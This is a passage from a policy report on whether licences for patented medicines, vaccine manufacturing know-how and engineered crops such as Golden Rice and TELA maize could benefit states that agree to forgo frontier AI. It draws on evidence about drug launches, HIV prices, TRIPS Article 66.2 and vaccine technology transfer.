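Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman tested this in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, using launch dates for 642 new drugs in 76 countries from 1983 to 2002. They counted a drug as launched in a country when anyone first sold it there, whether the originator or a copier. Many drugs launched late or not at all, especially in poorer countries.

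| Countries' income | Drugs launched within ten years | Time until a quarter of drugs had launched |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 27% | 9 years |
| Middle | 39% | 4 years |
| High | 47% | 2 years |

Countries with product patents of about 18 years or more had launch delays about 55 per cent shorter than countries with none, after allowing for income and population. The reduction ranged from about 30 to 69 per cent depending on the method, and the effect also held among low- and middle-income countries alone. Strict price controls lengthened delays by about 25 per cent.

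Governments choose their patent laws, so countries with strong patents may differ in other ways that attract drug companies. Cockburn and colleagues partly addressed this by following countries that changed their laws, and by using features of countries' political systems to predict their patent laws. They still found that long product patents sped up launches. The result is fairly convincing, although the data end before India introduced product patents.

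A drug can launch in a country without becoming available to most patients there. Companies launched sooner in countries with greater income inequality, probably because those countries had a wealthy minority who could pay. The economists did not measure prices, and they stress that the policies that speed up launches also tend to make drugs more expensive.

India doesn't fit the pattern. Duggan and colleagues saw no rise in the rate at which new drugs reached the Indian market after 2005, probably because India already had many companies that could copy a new drug and sell it across a large market. Malawi has neither the companies nor the market, so it relies more on a foreign company deciding that selling there is worthwhile.

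A promise of licences could therefore leave a small market without the drug. The originator might lose interest because generic makers may enter, while no generic maker finds the market large enough to register its product. Galasso and Schankerman found something similar, with launches falling for the first four years after the Medicines Patent Pool covered a country. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by naming at least one manufacturer that must register the drug by a fixed date.

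### The fall in HIV drug prices

The strongest evidence that patents can matter comes from HIV drugs. Before Cipla made its $350 offer in 2001, a year's treatment cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. By the end of that year, the patented drugs cost African buyers roughly $1,100, according to MSF. The Global Fund, which finances AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, made its first grants in 2002, and the American AIDS programme PEPFAR began in 2003, so their spending can't explain the earlier price cut.

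Generic competition was probably the main cause of the price cuts, but not the only one. Companies had already offered some African programmes discounts on the rich-country price. They were also under public pressure over their lawsuit against South Africa, and might have cut prices further even without generic competitors.

Cheaper drugs reached few people until the donors began paying for treatment. WHO estimated that about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment at the end of 2002, nearly two years after Cipla's offer, and about 810,000 at the end of 2005. Between January 2004 and March 2006, generic makers supplied 63 per cent of the HIV drugs that buyers reported to a WHO price database for the region, at about a third of the brand-name companies' prices on average. These lower prices meant the donors' money could treat many more people than it could have otherwise.

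Pooled buying had a smaller effect on prices. Brenda Waning and colleagues compared thousands of purchases of HIV drugs by poorer countries between 2002 and 2007. For 19 of 24 products, larger orders did not get lower prices. Nine of 13 generics were 6 to 36 per cent cheaper under agreements the Clinton Foundation negotiated for a group of countries. Fifteen of 18 brand-name drugs cost 23 to 498 per cent more than generics, even at the companies' special prices for poorer countries.

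These effects are harder to separate in later years. Donors' large and predictable orders drew more companies into the market, and competition among them lowered prices further. By 2023 the Global Fund was paying less than $45 a year per patient for a standard combination based on dolutegravir, a better drug than those of 2001. A patent could still keep a country out of this market, as happened in Colombia until the government licensed generic dolutegravir in 2024.

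What happened with HIV drugs may not happen with drugs for other diseases. HIV drugs are mostly pills, and Indian companies first combined them before India had product patents. Patients need them for life, so manufacturers could plan for steady orders, and donors were willing to pay for the treatment of millions of people. A new drug for Alzheimer's disease might have none of these advantages in Malawi.

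### Unpatented medicines that are still missing

When a patent expires, any manufacturer is free to make the drug without paying a royalty. Problems with access to off-patent medicines therefore show what even a perfect patent licence would not fix. Global Health Watch's *Medicines* reports the critics' point that many cheap, off-patent medicines remain unavailable in poor countries.

Surveys in about 30 developing countries between 2001 and 2007 found that, on average, public clinics had about 35 per cent of a basket of essential generics in stock, and private pharmacies about 63 per cent. Patients paid about 2.5 times an international reference price in the public sector and 6.5 times in private pharmacies. Middlemen's margins, taxes and poor purchasing added to the price long after any patent had expired.

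Recent figures are little better for some of the most common conditions. In 2025 WHO reported that all the medicines it recommends for high blood pressure were generally available in 28 per cent of low-income countries, compared with 93 per cent of high-income ones. Most of these drugs went off patent long ago and cost a few cents a day to make. Low- and middle-income countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people but receive less than a fifth of the morphine used in medicine. Morphine is over 200 years old, and the main obstacles to access are strict drug-control rules and doctors' fear of causing addiction.

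Price matters even for medicines that are in stock. WHO and the World Bank reported in December 2025 that medicines made up at least 55 per cent of patients' out-of-pocket health spending in three-quarters of the countries with data. The figure covers both patented and unpatented drugs, but patients in most of these countries mainly use old ones.

Despite these figures, patents can still matter for new drugs. A clinic with staff, tests and a donor may lack a new HIV drug only because the patented version is too expensive. But a licence would not help a clinic that has run out of blood pressure tablets, which are already legal to copy. If a developer state relied on licences alone, its new medicines would probably be as hard to find as these older ones.

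### Where a licence would be worth most

Lanjouw (2003), in *Intellectual Property and the Availability of Pharmaceuticals in Poor Countries*, argued that the benefits and costs of patents differ with the disease. The value of a licence also depends on the disease, as well as on the country that receives it. The table shows roughly what a patent licence would add for three states that forgo frontier AI if nothing else changed.

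| Product | Malawi | Brazil | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pill that donors will buy, e.g. for HIV | A lot, if a foreign factory may export it | A lot, since companies often leave Brazil out of their own licences | Some savings on few patients |
| New pill for cancer or Alzheimer's disease | Little until somebody pays for diagnosis and treatment | A lot | Large savings, but most patients would get the drug anyway |
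| New vaccine or antibody | Little without a manufacturer that has the know-how | Something, if its public laboratories can learn to make it | Little without a manufacturer that has the know-how |
| Medicine already off patent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Brazil would gain the most over the widest range of medicines, because it could use a licence immediately and has no general exemption from patents. Colombia's experience with dolutegravir suggests how much a country like Brazil might save on one drug.

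Until 2033, a licence on Malawi's own territory might only repeat a permission that the country already has as an LDC.

LDCs have not always used that freedom. In 2001 MSF counted patents on AZT with 3TC in 37 African countries. Only 19 African countries were not LDCs, so at least 18 of the 37 were LDCs, which TRIPS did not yet require to grant such patents. In such a country, a licence would let a health ministry buy generics without first changing the law or arguing with the patent holder.

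The factory supplying Malawi would most often be in India, which might refuse to sign the agreement or might develop frontier AI itself. If developer states then excluded Indian manufacturers, many of the poorest states that had signed would lose their cheapest supplier. If developer states included Indian manufacturers, India would gain the export business without having given anything up, so the licence would need to limit Indian factories to supplying the forgoing states.

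## Transferring the know-how to manufacture

If Malawi's new tuberculosis drug were a pill, an Indian factory with a licence could probably make it without help from the company that discovered it. If it were a vaccine, a licensed factory might still produce nothing for years, because the patent would leave out much of what the factory needed to know.

### Pills, antibodies and vaccines

Most pills contain a small molecule that chemists build through a fixed series of reactions, and laboratory tests can show whether a copy contains the same molecule. Some pills are harder to copy, as Novartis's warning about nilotinib's crystal forms suggests, but Indian companies have learned to make a great many pills without help.

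An antibody is a protein hundreds of times heavier than a typical drug molecule, and living cells have to produce it. The manufacturer puts the gene for the antibody into cells, picks one that grows well, and grows its whole stock from that cell. It then cultures the cells in large tanks and separates the antibody from the rest of the broth. A small change in temperature or nutrients can alter the sugars that the cells attach to the protein, which may change how the drug behaves in the body. No test can detect every difference, so regulators evaluate the manufacturing process as well as the product.

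Someone copying an antibody from its patent must develop a new cell line and a new manufacturing process, then compare the result with the original in people. The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that this takes eight to ten years and costs $100–200 million, compared with three to five years and $1–5 million for a generic pill. Regulators have relaxed some requirements since, so the gap may have narrowed. Many vaccines are difficult to copy for the same reasons.

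A licensee could skip most of this work if the originator sent a sample of its cell line, its process records (including records of failed batches), its quality tests, and staff who had run the process. Even then, production can go wrong. In early 2021 workers at Emergent BioSolutions, an experienced American contractor, contaminated an ingredient of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine and ruined about 15 million doses.

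### Article 66.2 of TRIPS

Rich states have already promised to encourage this kind of help. Under Article 66.2 of TRIPS, developed countries "shall provide incentives" for their companies and institutions to transfer technology to LDCs, so that LDCs can "create a sound and viable technological base".

Watal and Caminero (2018), in the WTO staff paper *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement*, read "shall" in Article 66.2 as creating a mandatory duty with no end date. In 1989 Bangladesh had asked, on behalf of the least-developed countries, for effective technology transfer and exemptions from the patent rules. Brazil wanted patent owners to have a duty to transfer technology to the countries that protected their patents, but negotiators gave it no equivalent of Article 66.2. Brazil therefore has no claim under that article, and neither would a rich forgoing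 state like Norway.

TRIPS does not define "technology transfer" or "incentives", and WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developed. For several years nobody checked what governments were doing. The TRIPS Council, the committee of WTO members that oversees the agreement, first put the article on its agenda in December 1998, when Haiti asked how members were carrying it out. The first reports mostly described ordinary aid, and the WTO staff who summarised them in 2000 could seldom tell programmes for LDCs from those for developing countries in general.

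Zambia's delegate pressed for something stricter, and on 19 February 2003 the council adopted a reporting decision. Developed members must file a detailed report every third year and an update in each of the years between. The reports must identify the incentives, the agency that provides them and the companies or institutions that can receive them, and include any available information on how the incentives work in practice. LDCs had also wanted the reports to include the terms on which companies transferred technology. The EU replied that it could not supply them, partly because companies treat much of this information as confidential. The decision lists the terms only as an example of useful further information, and it protects business secrets.

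### What the reports contained

Watal and Caminero counted 239 reports to the council from 2003 to 2016, out of the 490 it would have received if every developed member and every EU state had reported each year. The EU and the developed countries outside it filed 104 of an expected 126, though Iceland never filed one. Individual EU states filed 135 of 364, but the EU's own programmes partly cover them, so the shortfall looks worse than it is.

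Reporting a programme doesn't prove that it transferred any technology. The programmes that governments listed included EU support for Zambia's elections and Japanese courses on intellectual property for officials from LDCs. Japan argues that stronger intellectual property protection encourages companies to bring in technology. LDCs reply that such courses are technical assistance, which rich countries must provide under a different article.

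In *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (2008), Suerie Moon reviewed all 830 pages of reports that governments filed from 1999 to 2007 and found 292 separate programmes. Only 90 specifically targeted LDCs in the WTO, and 64 of those, or 22 per cent of all the programmes, involved transferring technology. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, and Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer.

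Moon counted most measures that might help a country absorb technology, even support for primary schools, so a stricter definition would have lowered the 22 per cent. She also relied on governments' own reports, which probably overstated their efforts. On the other hand, counting programmes gives a small scholarship scheme the same weight as a large investment fund. She could not correct for this because only half of the entries gave a budget. She did not try to measure how much technology had been transferred.

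Moon also asked whether the article had changed what governments did, and found that only Sweden explicitly linked a programme to it. Her update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011), found little evidence of significant incentives beyond what rich countries would have offered anyway. She did the audit partly to help judge similar offers in other treaties, where states promise technology in exchange for a concession. A promise to license technologies to states that forgo frontier AI would be such an offer.

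### Incentives or results

Developed states answer that they must provide incentives but don't have to achieve results, and the text supports them. Watal and Caminero read it the same way. The United States told the council in 2000 that a country already in compliance had nothing further to do. The EU has pointed out that private companies hold most technology, and that a transfer needs both a firm willing to provide the technology and a firm that wants it.

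The European argument has some force. The economist Dominique Foray told a panel, according to IP-Watch's *Panel policy answers needed to boost technology transfer to LDCs* (2008), that countries better able to absorb technology attract more foreign investment, which in turn improves their ability to absorb it. LDCs start with little of either, so companies left to themselves will mostly go elsewhere. That is a reason for governments to offer stronger incentives. The LDC Group's *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2* (2018) suggested discussing technology-transfer conditions in government contracts carried out in LDCs, and royalties for companies that transfer technology. Australia had once told the council that paying companies was possibly among the most effective methods.

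LDCs have done little to check the reports. According to Watal and Caminero, none had told the council whether a reported programme had worked. LDC delegations in Geneva are small and cover many organisations, and the reports are long and often late. No LDC had brought a formal complaint by 2008, and Moon thought the wording too vague to predict how a case would end. An AI agreement shouldn't leave the checking to diplomats from countries like Malawi. Developer states could pay an independent auditor to visit the factories.

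The WTO has held a workshop on the reports every year since 2008, and it offered LDC officials 30 places at the three-day 2026 session. *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, a staff paper (van Weelde, Wu and colleagues, 2023), reviewed 708 programmes for 2018 to 2020. It also surveyed the LDCs, whose priorities were agriculture, the environment, information technology, and health. The programmes fell into seven categories, including intellectual property and "business, trade and finance", which were not among those priorities.

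A separate WTO working group on technology transfer has existed since 2001. *Navigating the WTO's Working Group on Trade and Transfer of Technology* (Syam, 2024) describes it as struggling to produce meaningful outcomes. The group elected a new chair in May 2026 and discussed how to continue its work (WTO, *Members discuss next steps for technology transfer work following MC14*, 2026). UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, examined eight special measures for LDCs, including Article 66.2, and judged their effects "largely symbolic".

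### The climate treaties

Moon thought the 1992 UN climate convention was a better model. It lists the developed states that must both promote and finance transfers of climate technology. It also recognises that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver money and technology. A state that forgoes frontier AI might want the same link, so that its duty to abstain would lapse if the promised technology never came.

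Such a link is useful only if the parties can tell whether the technology has arrived. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, developed countries now report every two years on the support they provide. Li (2026), in *Transparency Without Results*, reviewed the first round of reports for the South Centre and found that the reporting rules often ask for information only "to the extent possible" or "if available". Governments used at least five methods to define and track technology transfer, so nobody can add up their figures. Many reported technology projects without their cost, or spending without the technology it paid for. They described plans and strategies more often than results.

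Governments marked about 45 per cent of the reported support as "ongoing". An ongoing training programme may already have trained many people, so Li goes too far in concluding that nearly half of the claimed support has not yet reached developing countries. The reports don't show how many people have been trained, and a developing country would find it hard to use them to argue that rich countries had broken their promise. In Belém in 2025, governments agreed on a new programme to help developing countries carry out their technology priorities, but it places no new obligations on rich countries.

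### Moderna's pledge and the WHO pool

On 8 October 2020, Moderna pledged not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but the pledge did not include process records, staff or trial data. Nobody else brought a copy of its vaccine to market, though lack of know-how was probably not the only reason. A copier would also have needed its own trials and a buyer, and couldn't be sure when Moderna would declare the pandemic over.

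In March 2022 the company narrowed the pledge. It would never enforce the patents in 92 low- and middle-income countries, but it expected manufacturers elsewhere, including those in South Africa, to ask for a licence. That August Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech for infringement and sought damages for sales made after the change. A company can revise a pledge like this with a press release, so a forgoing state should insist on a signed licence.

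WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool on 29 May 2020 and invited companies to share patents, data and know-how through it with any capable manufacturer. Pfizer's chief executive called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous". Spain's national research council granted the pool its first licence, for an antibody test, in November 2021. The US National Institutes of Health added 11 technologies in 2022, and the Taiwanese company Medigen licensed its vaccine in August 2023, three months after WHO declared the emergency over. None of the companies that made the most widely used vaccines took part. WHO replaced the pool with a broader programme in 2024.

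The Medicines Patent Pool is also voluntary, but it usually asks companies for patent rights in countries where they expect to earn little. The COVID-19 pool asked for know-how, ideally for use worldwide, when rich countries were paying high prices for the product. It offered companies no payment that could compete with those sales. Companies would also refuse developer states that merely invited them to share the know-how for a valuable new vaccine.

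### Afrigen's copy of the Moderna vaccine

In June 2021, while WTO members were still arguing over the waiver, WHO chose a group in South Africa to learn to make mRNA vaccines and teach others. Afrigen, a small biotechnology company in Cape Town, would develop the process. Biovac, a vaccine company partly owned by the South African government, would be the first to receive it. The country's Medical Research Council and several universities supplied research, and the Medicines Patent Pool helped run the programme.

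An mRNA vaccine is easier to copy than most vaccines because enzymes, rather than living cells, make its active ingredient. The manufacturer uses an enzyme to copy a DNA template into RNA, purifies the RNA and encloses it in tiny particles of fat. Afrigen announced in February 2022 that it had made Moderna's vaccine in its laboratory without Moderna's help. It worked from an RNA sequence that scientists at Stanford had worked out from drops left in used vials and posted online.

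A small team had shown within a year that it could rebuild a modern vaccine without the originator. Making it reliably in bulk took much longer. On 30 June 2026, Afrigen (2026) announced that South Africa's regulator had certified its factory to make products for early and mid-stage clinical trials, but not to sell a vaccine. The company says this took four years from the original concept. The programme had a budget of roughly $100 million for its first five years, with European governments and Canada among the main donors, and now has partners on four continents. WHO's director-general said the next phase must focus on sustainability and a stronger pipeline of products.

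In the same month, on 1 June 2021, Brazil's public health institute, Fiocruz, signed an agreement with AstraZeneca to receive the full process for making the Oxford vaccine. It delivered the first doses made entirely in Brazil in February 2022. Fiocruz started well ahead of Afrigen, which had to build a plant and a team. It already had a large vaccine plant and had spent months preparing the vaccine from imported active ingredient and filling vials with it. Even so, AstraZeneca's cooperation probably saved Fiocruz years.

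No company can withdraw know-how that people have rebuilt for themselves. Afrigen can teach its process to a factory in Senegal without asking Moderna, though patents may still limit what Afrigen or the factory can sell. Malawi would benefit from the programme only if one of these factories got a vaccine approved and sold it there.

### Named sites, staff time, deadlines and payment

Suppose a Californian company owns an AI-designed tuberculosis vaccine, and the United States has promised forgoing states the ability to make it. The agreement should name the factories, so that the company can check each site's tanks, power supply and local regulator before it sends anything. One plant can supply a whole region, so Malawi, for example, doesn't need its own, but a second plant in the region would protect the supply if one failed.

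Biovac's cholera vaccine shows why a named project is clearer than a general promise. WPXI's *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes a vaccine based on technology from the International Vaccine Institute, a non-profit in South Korea that had earlier transferred a cholera vaccine to manufacturers in India and South Korea. Biovac is running clinical trials and hopes to produce the vaccine from start to finish by late 2028. It could miss that date, but the delay would be easy to see. A new plant beside its present one in Cape Town, supported by a €75 million loan from the EU's investment bank, could make about 150 million vaccine doses of all kinds a year. Africa needs more than a billion doses a year and makes about 1 per cent of them.

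The contract should also state how many staff the company will send, for how long and with what experience. If the Californian company sent 12 experienced engineers for ten months, at $25,000 each a month, the cost would be $3 million, which is small beside the price of a plant. Their absence might be a bigger loss to the company than their pay, because it would need the same people to launch the vaccine at home. General training helps the receiving side to prepare. ICGEB's *Training for African vaccine manufacturing* (2026) describes a technology-transfer course in Trieste that staff from African vaccine makers completed in November. However, a course can teach a company's own process only if the company takes part.

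The deadlines for the transfer need to carry a consequence if they are missed. The company might have 90 days after its first regulatory approval to hand over its process records, materials and quality tests. The factory might then have two years to make three successive batches that meet the standard. If the company caused a delay, the developer state would supply Malawi with doses at the agreed price until the factory was ready. Article 66.2 and the climate treaties provide no such remedy. The company could also deposit its records and a sample of any cell line with an independent body before the final trials, in case it went bankrupt or a new owner refused to cooperate.

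Companies would charge more for know-how than for a patent licence, because they can't take know-how back. Once a factory's engineers have learned to make one antibody, they will be better at making others, including ones that compete with the originator's products. A licence can restrict where the factory sells the first antibody, but it can hardly stop the engineers from using what they have learned.

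Part of the payment should therefore depend on production. From a $20 million fee, the company could receive $5 million for the handover, $5 million when the three batches passed, and $1 for each of the first 10 million doses the factory sold. If it handed over the process on paper but the factory never managed to make the vaccine, it would receive only $5 million. The vaccine buyer Gavi is trying a related approach with the manufacturers themselves. Semafor's *Africa's vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) reports that Gavi's ten-year, $1.2 billion accelerator links payments to demand, and that Gavi expected to make the first payment in the second half of 2026.

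This arrangement fails if nobody orders the vaccine. In 2022 the South African company Aspen won the right to sell Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine under its own brand in Africa, but it received no orders in the following months. Moderna suspended its plan for a factory in Kenya in 2024 because demand had collapsed. If the same happened to the tuberculosis vaccine, the Californian company would lose $10 million even though it had transferred its process properly. It would probably refuse to sign unless the developer state promised to pay for a minimum number of doses.

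## Licensing genetically engineered crops

A new crop is easier to copy than a vaccine. A vaccine factory needs the originator's cells, records and staff, but a breeder with a few handfuls of seed can grow more. Two projects have nevertheless struggled to get genetically engineered crops to poor farmers. Golden Rice contains a source of vitamin A, and TELA maize resists insects and tolerates drought. Both projects had free licences early on and then spent most of their time on breeding, government approval and lawsuits.

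### Genes, varieties and saved seed

A drug's most important patent is usually the one on its molecule. An engineered plant can depend on dozens of patents with different owners, covering the inserted gene, the stretch of DNA that switches it on, and the method of getting both into a plant cell. Laboratories also share genes and plant material under contracts that restrict their use even in countries where nobody holds a patent.

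Plant variety protection is a right separate from patents. It covers a finished variety, such as a particular rice. The breeder must show that the variety is new, distinct from existing ones, uniform, and stable from one generation to the next. Other breeders can normally use a protected variety to develop their own, but a patent on a gene in it may prevent this. Countries may offer variety protection instead of plant patents, so a state that forgoes frontier AI may need a licence from the patent owner, the variety owner, both or neither.

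Rice plants mostly fertilise themselves, so farmers can save part of the harvest and replant it. Most commercial maize is grown from hybrid seed, a cross between two different parent lines. Grain saved from that crop yields less when replanted, so farmers buy new seed every year. A free licence on a rice gene could therefore stay useful with little further help, while a licence on hybrid maize is useful only while a seed company keeps producing the seed.

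Farmers also can't legally plant an engineered crop until their own government has judged it safe for people and the environment. Regulators approve an "event", which is one insertion of DNA at one place in the genome. They usually want greenhouse tests and then isolated field trials before they allow open planting. The variety must also pass national yield trials. A small country's medicines regulator can rely on an American or WHO decision, but its crop regulator can do so less easily because pests and wild relatives differ from place to place.

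Neighbouring farmers may object too. *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial* (Ng, 2026) reports that 61 organisations opposed a field trial of a rice that tolerates weedkiller and resists disease. They feared that it would cross with conventional and wild rice, and said that Malaysian law gave farmers too little compensation for contaminated harvests. An AI agreement could set up a compensation fund, but this would not stop the rice from crossing with other varieties.

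### Golden Rice

Rice makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in its leaves but not in the grain. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months, according to WHO figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Because breeders had no naturally yellow rice, Ingo Potrykus in Switzerland and Peter Beyer in Germany turned to genetic engineering in the 1990s. In 2000 they reported a rice with yellow grains containing beta-carotene.

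Potrykus wanted to give golden rice away, but a patent survey found 70 patents with 32 owners on the technology he had used, according to a 2001 article quoted by EcoNexus (2003), a research group critical of engineered crops. The survey also listed about 15 materials that other laboratories had supplied under contract. The figure of 70 overstates the problem, because the owners had filed few of these patents in the poor countries where rice is the staple food.

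In 2001 the inventors licensed the commercial rights to Syngenta, a Swiss seed and pesticide company. In return, Syngenta supported free use in developing countries and helped to clear the other companies' patents. The inventors could then pass free licences to public rice institutes, on these terms:

- Farmers in developing countries pay nothing if they earn less than $10,000 a year from farming.
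- Institutes may put the trait only into publicly owned varieties. They may not combine it with another engineered trait unless the public sector controls that one too, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice, Part 4* (2019) explains.
- Farmers may replant their harvest or sell it locally, but nobody may export it for sale, according to IRRI, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines.

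These terms suited the smallholders the inventors had in mind. They would give nothing to Norway and little to Brazil's large commercial farms, and the export ban would be a serious drawback for any forgoing state that sells grain abroad.

The first Golden Rice contained too little beta-carotene to do much good. In 2005 Syngenta's scientists reported a version with up to 23 times as much, mainly because they had replaced a daffodil gene with one from maize. The company then gave up its commercial interest, since hardly anyone in rich countries lacks vitamin A, and passed the rights and improved seed to the inventors' licensees in 2006, according to Ag-West Bio, a Canadian biotechnology association.

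IRRI and PhilRice, the Philippine government's rice institute, spent the following years breeding the trait into Asian varieties. The first event they chose yielded less than the local rice in field trials. Indian researchers working with the same event found that the new DNA had landed inside a gene that rice needs for normal growth. The institutes switched to another event and had to repeat much of the work. In 2013 activists destroyed one of the trial fields.

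In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting of Golden Rice, and in 2022 it registered a variety under the name Malusog 1. That October the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others petitioned the Supreme Court, the Inquirer reports. The court issued a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and sent the case to the Court of Appeals. On 17 April 2024 the appeal judges revoked the permit, citing conflicting scientific views about the risks. The judges barred commercial planting until the government agencies had proved that the rice was safe and that they had followed the law.

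IRRI pointed out that regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had judged the rice safe to eat. Those decisions address the health question but not the environmental one, because none of the four countries approved the rice for planting. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. In December 2025 the court was still considering the case and the ban was still in force, according to a US government report summarised in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects to distribute the rice had also stopped.

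### Where the years went

| Years | What mainly held Golden Rice back |
|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | Permission to use other people's patents |
| 2001–2005 | Too little beta-carotene in the grain |
| 2006–2017 | Breeding and field trials |
| 2017–2021 | Philippine safety review |
| 2022 onwards | The court case |

Patents account for about one of the 21 years between the publication of Golden Rice and its approval for planting. A patent filed in 2000 would have expired in 2020, before Golden Rice received its planting permit.

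In the later rows, regulatory delays are harder to separate from technical ones, because breeders needed official permission for each field trial and regulators wanted data that only trials could supply. Supporters of the rice blame regulation for most of the delay, while critics say the main cause was that the crop was not ready. The switch from one transformation event to another supports the critics' account of the years before 2017. Since 2022 the lawsuit has been the main obstacle.

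*The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), from ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes engineered crops, gives two very different figures for how long Philippine approval takes. At a seminar for judges, a government specialist said a standard review lasts 35 to 40 working days, while another speaker put the whole safety assessment at 10 to 14 years. The shorter figure is the time officials need to judge an application, and the longer one covers the work of producing the evidence. Opponents could reasonably object that ISAAA organised the seminar with an industry association and that members of both courts that have handled the Golden Rice case took part.

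The Philippines accepts some engineered crops. It approved insect-resistant maize in 2002, and farmers planted engineered maize on 709,000 hectares in 2024, according to ISAAA (2026). The seed costs about twice as much as ordinary hybrids, but farmers plant it because it raises productivity, by an average of 30 per cent in surveys of four provinces. Companies could also pay for approvals and marketing from their sales, and much of the maize feeds animals, which may have reduced public concern. Golden Rice benefits the people who eat it, but even under a free licence it doesn't raise farmers' income unless buyers pay more for yellow rice.

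### Objections to Golden Rice

Critics calculated in 2001 that an adult would have to eat several kilograms of the first Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. The 2005 version mostly answered that objection. The approved rice contains less beta-carotene than the best laboratory lines, but its developers estimate it could meet 30 to 50 per cent of a young child's vitamin A needs. The benefit depends on how much rice the child eats, how long the family has stored it, and whether the meal includes fat, which helps the body absorb beta-carotene. IRRI planned to have independent researchers test the effect on people's vitamin A levels once regulators had approved the rice. Opponents can point to the lack of this evidence, but the ban that resulted from their lawsuit makes it harder to collect.

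MASIPAG has a broader objection, which it repeated in June 2026 after the Philippines approved another engineered rice, with extra iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports the group's view that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, which "techno-fixes" leave in place. Supporters reply that children need vitamin A before poverty ends. Vitamin A capsules already help many children, but health workers have to hand out more every few months, whereas families could keep growing the vitamin A rice.

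The political objections concern control. GMWatch's *Golden Rice is a Syngenta product* (2014) asks who would decide whether a family earned more than $10,000, and whether the company would check its tax returns. The licence counts income from farming, and most Filipino rice farmers earn far less than the limit, so the question would affect few of them. But GMWatch is right that the wording leaves room for dispute over family farms. An AI agreement could avoid this by licensing whole countries. Greenpeace argues that engineered crops take control of seed away from farmers. Farmers may replant Golden Rice, which answers this objection for that crop but not for hybrid maize.

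### Drought-tolerant and insect-resistant maize

The Water Efficient Maize for Africa project (WEMA) began in 2008. The African Agricultural Technology Foundation (AATF), a non-profit in Nairobi that obtains technology for small farmers, led it with the international maize centre CIMMYT, the American company Monsanto and the research institutes of several African countries. Monsanto offered its genes royalty-free from the start. The project continues as TELA, and Bayer has since bought Monsanto.

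Premium Times' *What Are Nigerians Eating?* (2026) reports that, under a 2019 agreement, AATF holds a royalty-free licence that it can pass on to seed companies. The companies must report their sales each year, test every batch for genetic purity and discard seed that fails, according to IITA, an African crop research institute.

The value of the free licence to farmers is uncertain. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Royalty-free genes reduce GMO seed costs in Africa* (2019), AATF's Emmanuel Okogbenin said that seed could otherwise cost twice as much, while a Ugandan maize breeder put royalties at 3 to 5 per cent of the price. On seed at 5,000 naira a kilogram, 5 per cent is 250 naira. Both estimates could be right if a company with exclusive rights to a gene raises the seed price by far more than the royalty. The licence would then help farmers mainly by letting several companies compete.

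ISAAA's *AATF Receives Multi-million Grant for Bt Maize Commercialization in Africa* (2018) reports that in field trials in five countries, the maize tolerated drought better and had excellent protection against stem borers and partial protection against fall armyworm, a caterpillar that reached Africa in 2016. Kenya News Agency's *Farmers demand lifting court cases to allow Bt maize* gives yields 30 to 50 per cent higher. Such figures depend on how bad the pests and the weather were, and most come from the project's supporters. Some are plainly wrong. ISAAA's *Transgenic Maize Trials Show Outstanding Results in Nigeria* quotes an estimate that farmers would save over 3 billion naira in insecticide on 500 hectares, which is over 6 million naira a hectare, so somebody probably misstated the area.

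The seven countries in the project have gone in different directions:

- **South Africa** already grew engineered maize and was the first to sell TELA seed. Its regulators later refused a version that added drought tolerance and a weedkiller-tolerance gene to insect resistance, finding the evidence of benefit insufficient. In 2024 an appeal court set aside the earlier approval of the drought gene.
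- **Nigeria** allowed open planting in October 2021 and released four varieties in January 2024.
- **Ethiopia** has approved the maize for commercial release, according to AgbioInvestor's *Ethiopia Approves GM Maize for Commercial Production*.
- **Kenya** has approved the maize, but lawsuits have kept it out of farmers' fields.
- **Mozambique** has run successful field trials.
- **Tanzania** stopped its trials in 2021.
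- **Uganda** has no legal route to commercial planting, because its president twice declined to sign a biosafety law.

Kenya lifted a ten-year ban on engineered crops in 2022, and judges dismissed challenges to the decision in 2023 and 2024. *Science wins as Kenyan court dismisses landmark case against GMOs* (2023), published by Alliance for Science, which promotes engineered crops, reports that six varieties had completed their official tests while the first case was pending. According to Kenya News Agency, a 2025 ruling overturned the decision to lift the ban, and the disputes have continued into 2026.

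Nigeria has made the most progress since 2021, though on a small scale. AATF estimates that 8,000 to 10,000 farmers planted TELA maize in 2024, in a country where millions grow maize. UA.News' *GM TELA maize appears in Nigerian markets* reports that farmers and distributors see scarce and expensive seed as the main obstacles. The seed first sold for up to 9,500 naira a kilogram, and the price later fell to between 4,500 and 7,000. Premium Times spent 13 months tracing the grain to markets and kitchens. It found no verified evidence of harm to health, but most buyers did not know whether their maize was engineered. Kenya's experience suggests that a government should settle questions about labelling before opponents take them to court.

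The same partnership bred drought-tolerant maize, without inserted genes, that needed no biosafety approval. It released 125 of these hybrids across the seven countries between 2013 and the early 2020s, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. The first came five years after the project began, while Nigeria's engineered varieties took sixteen. Breeding the new genes into local maize explains some of the gap, but both kinds had the same sponsors and came without royalties, so the rest is probably due mostly to biosafety rules and opposition.

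### What AI changes in crop design

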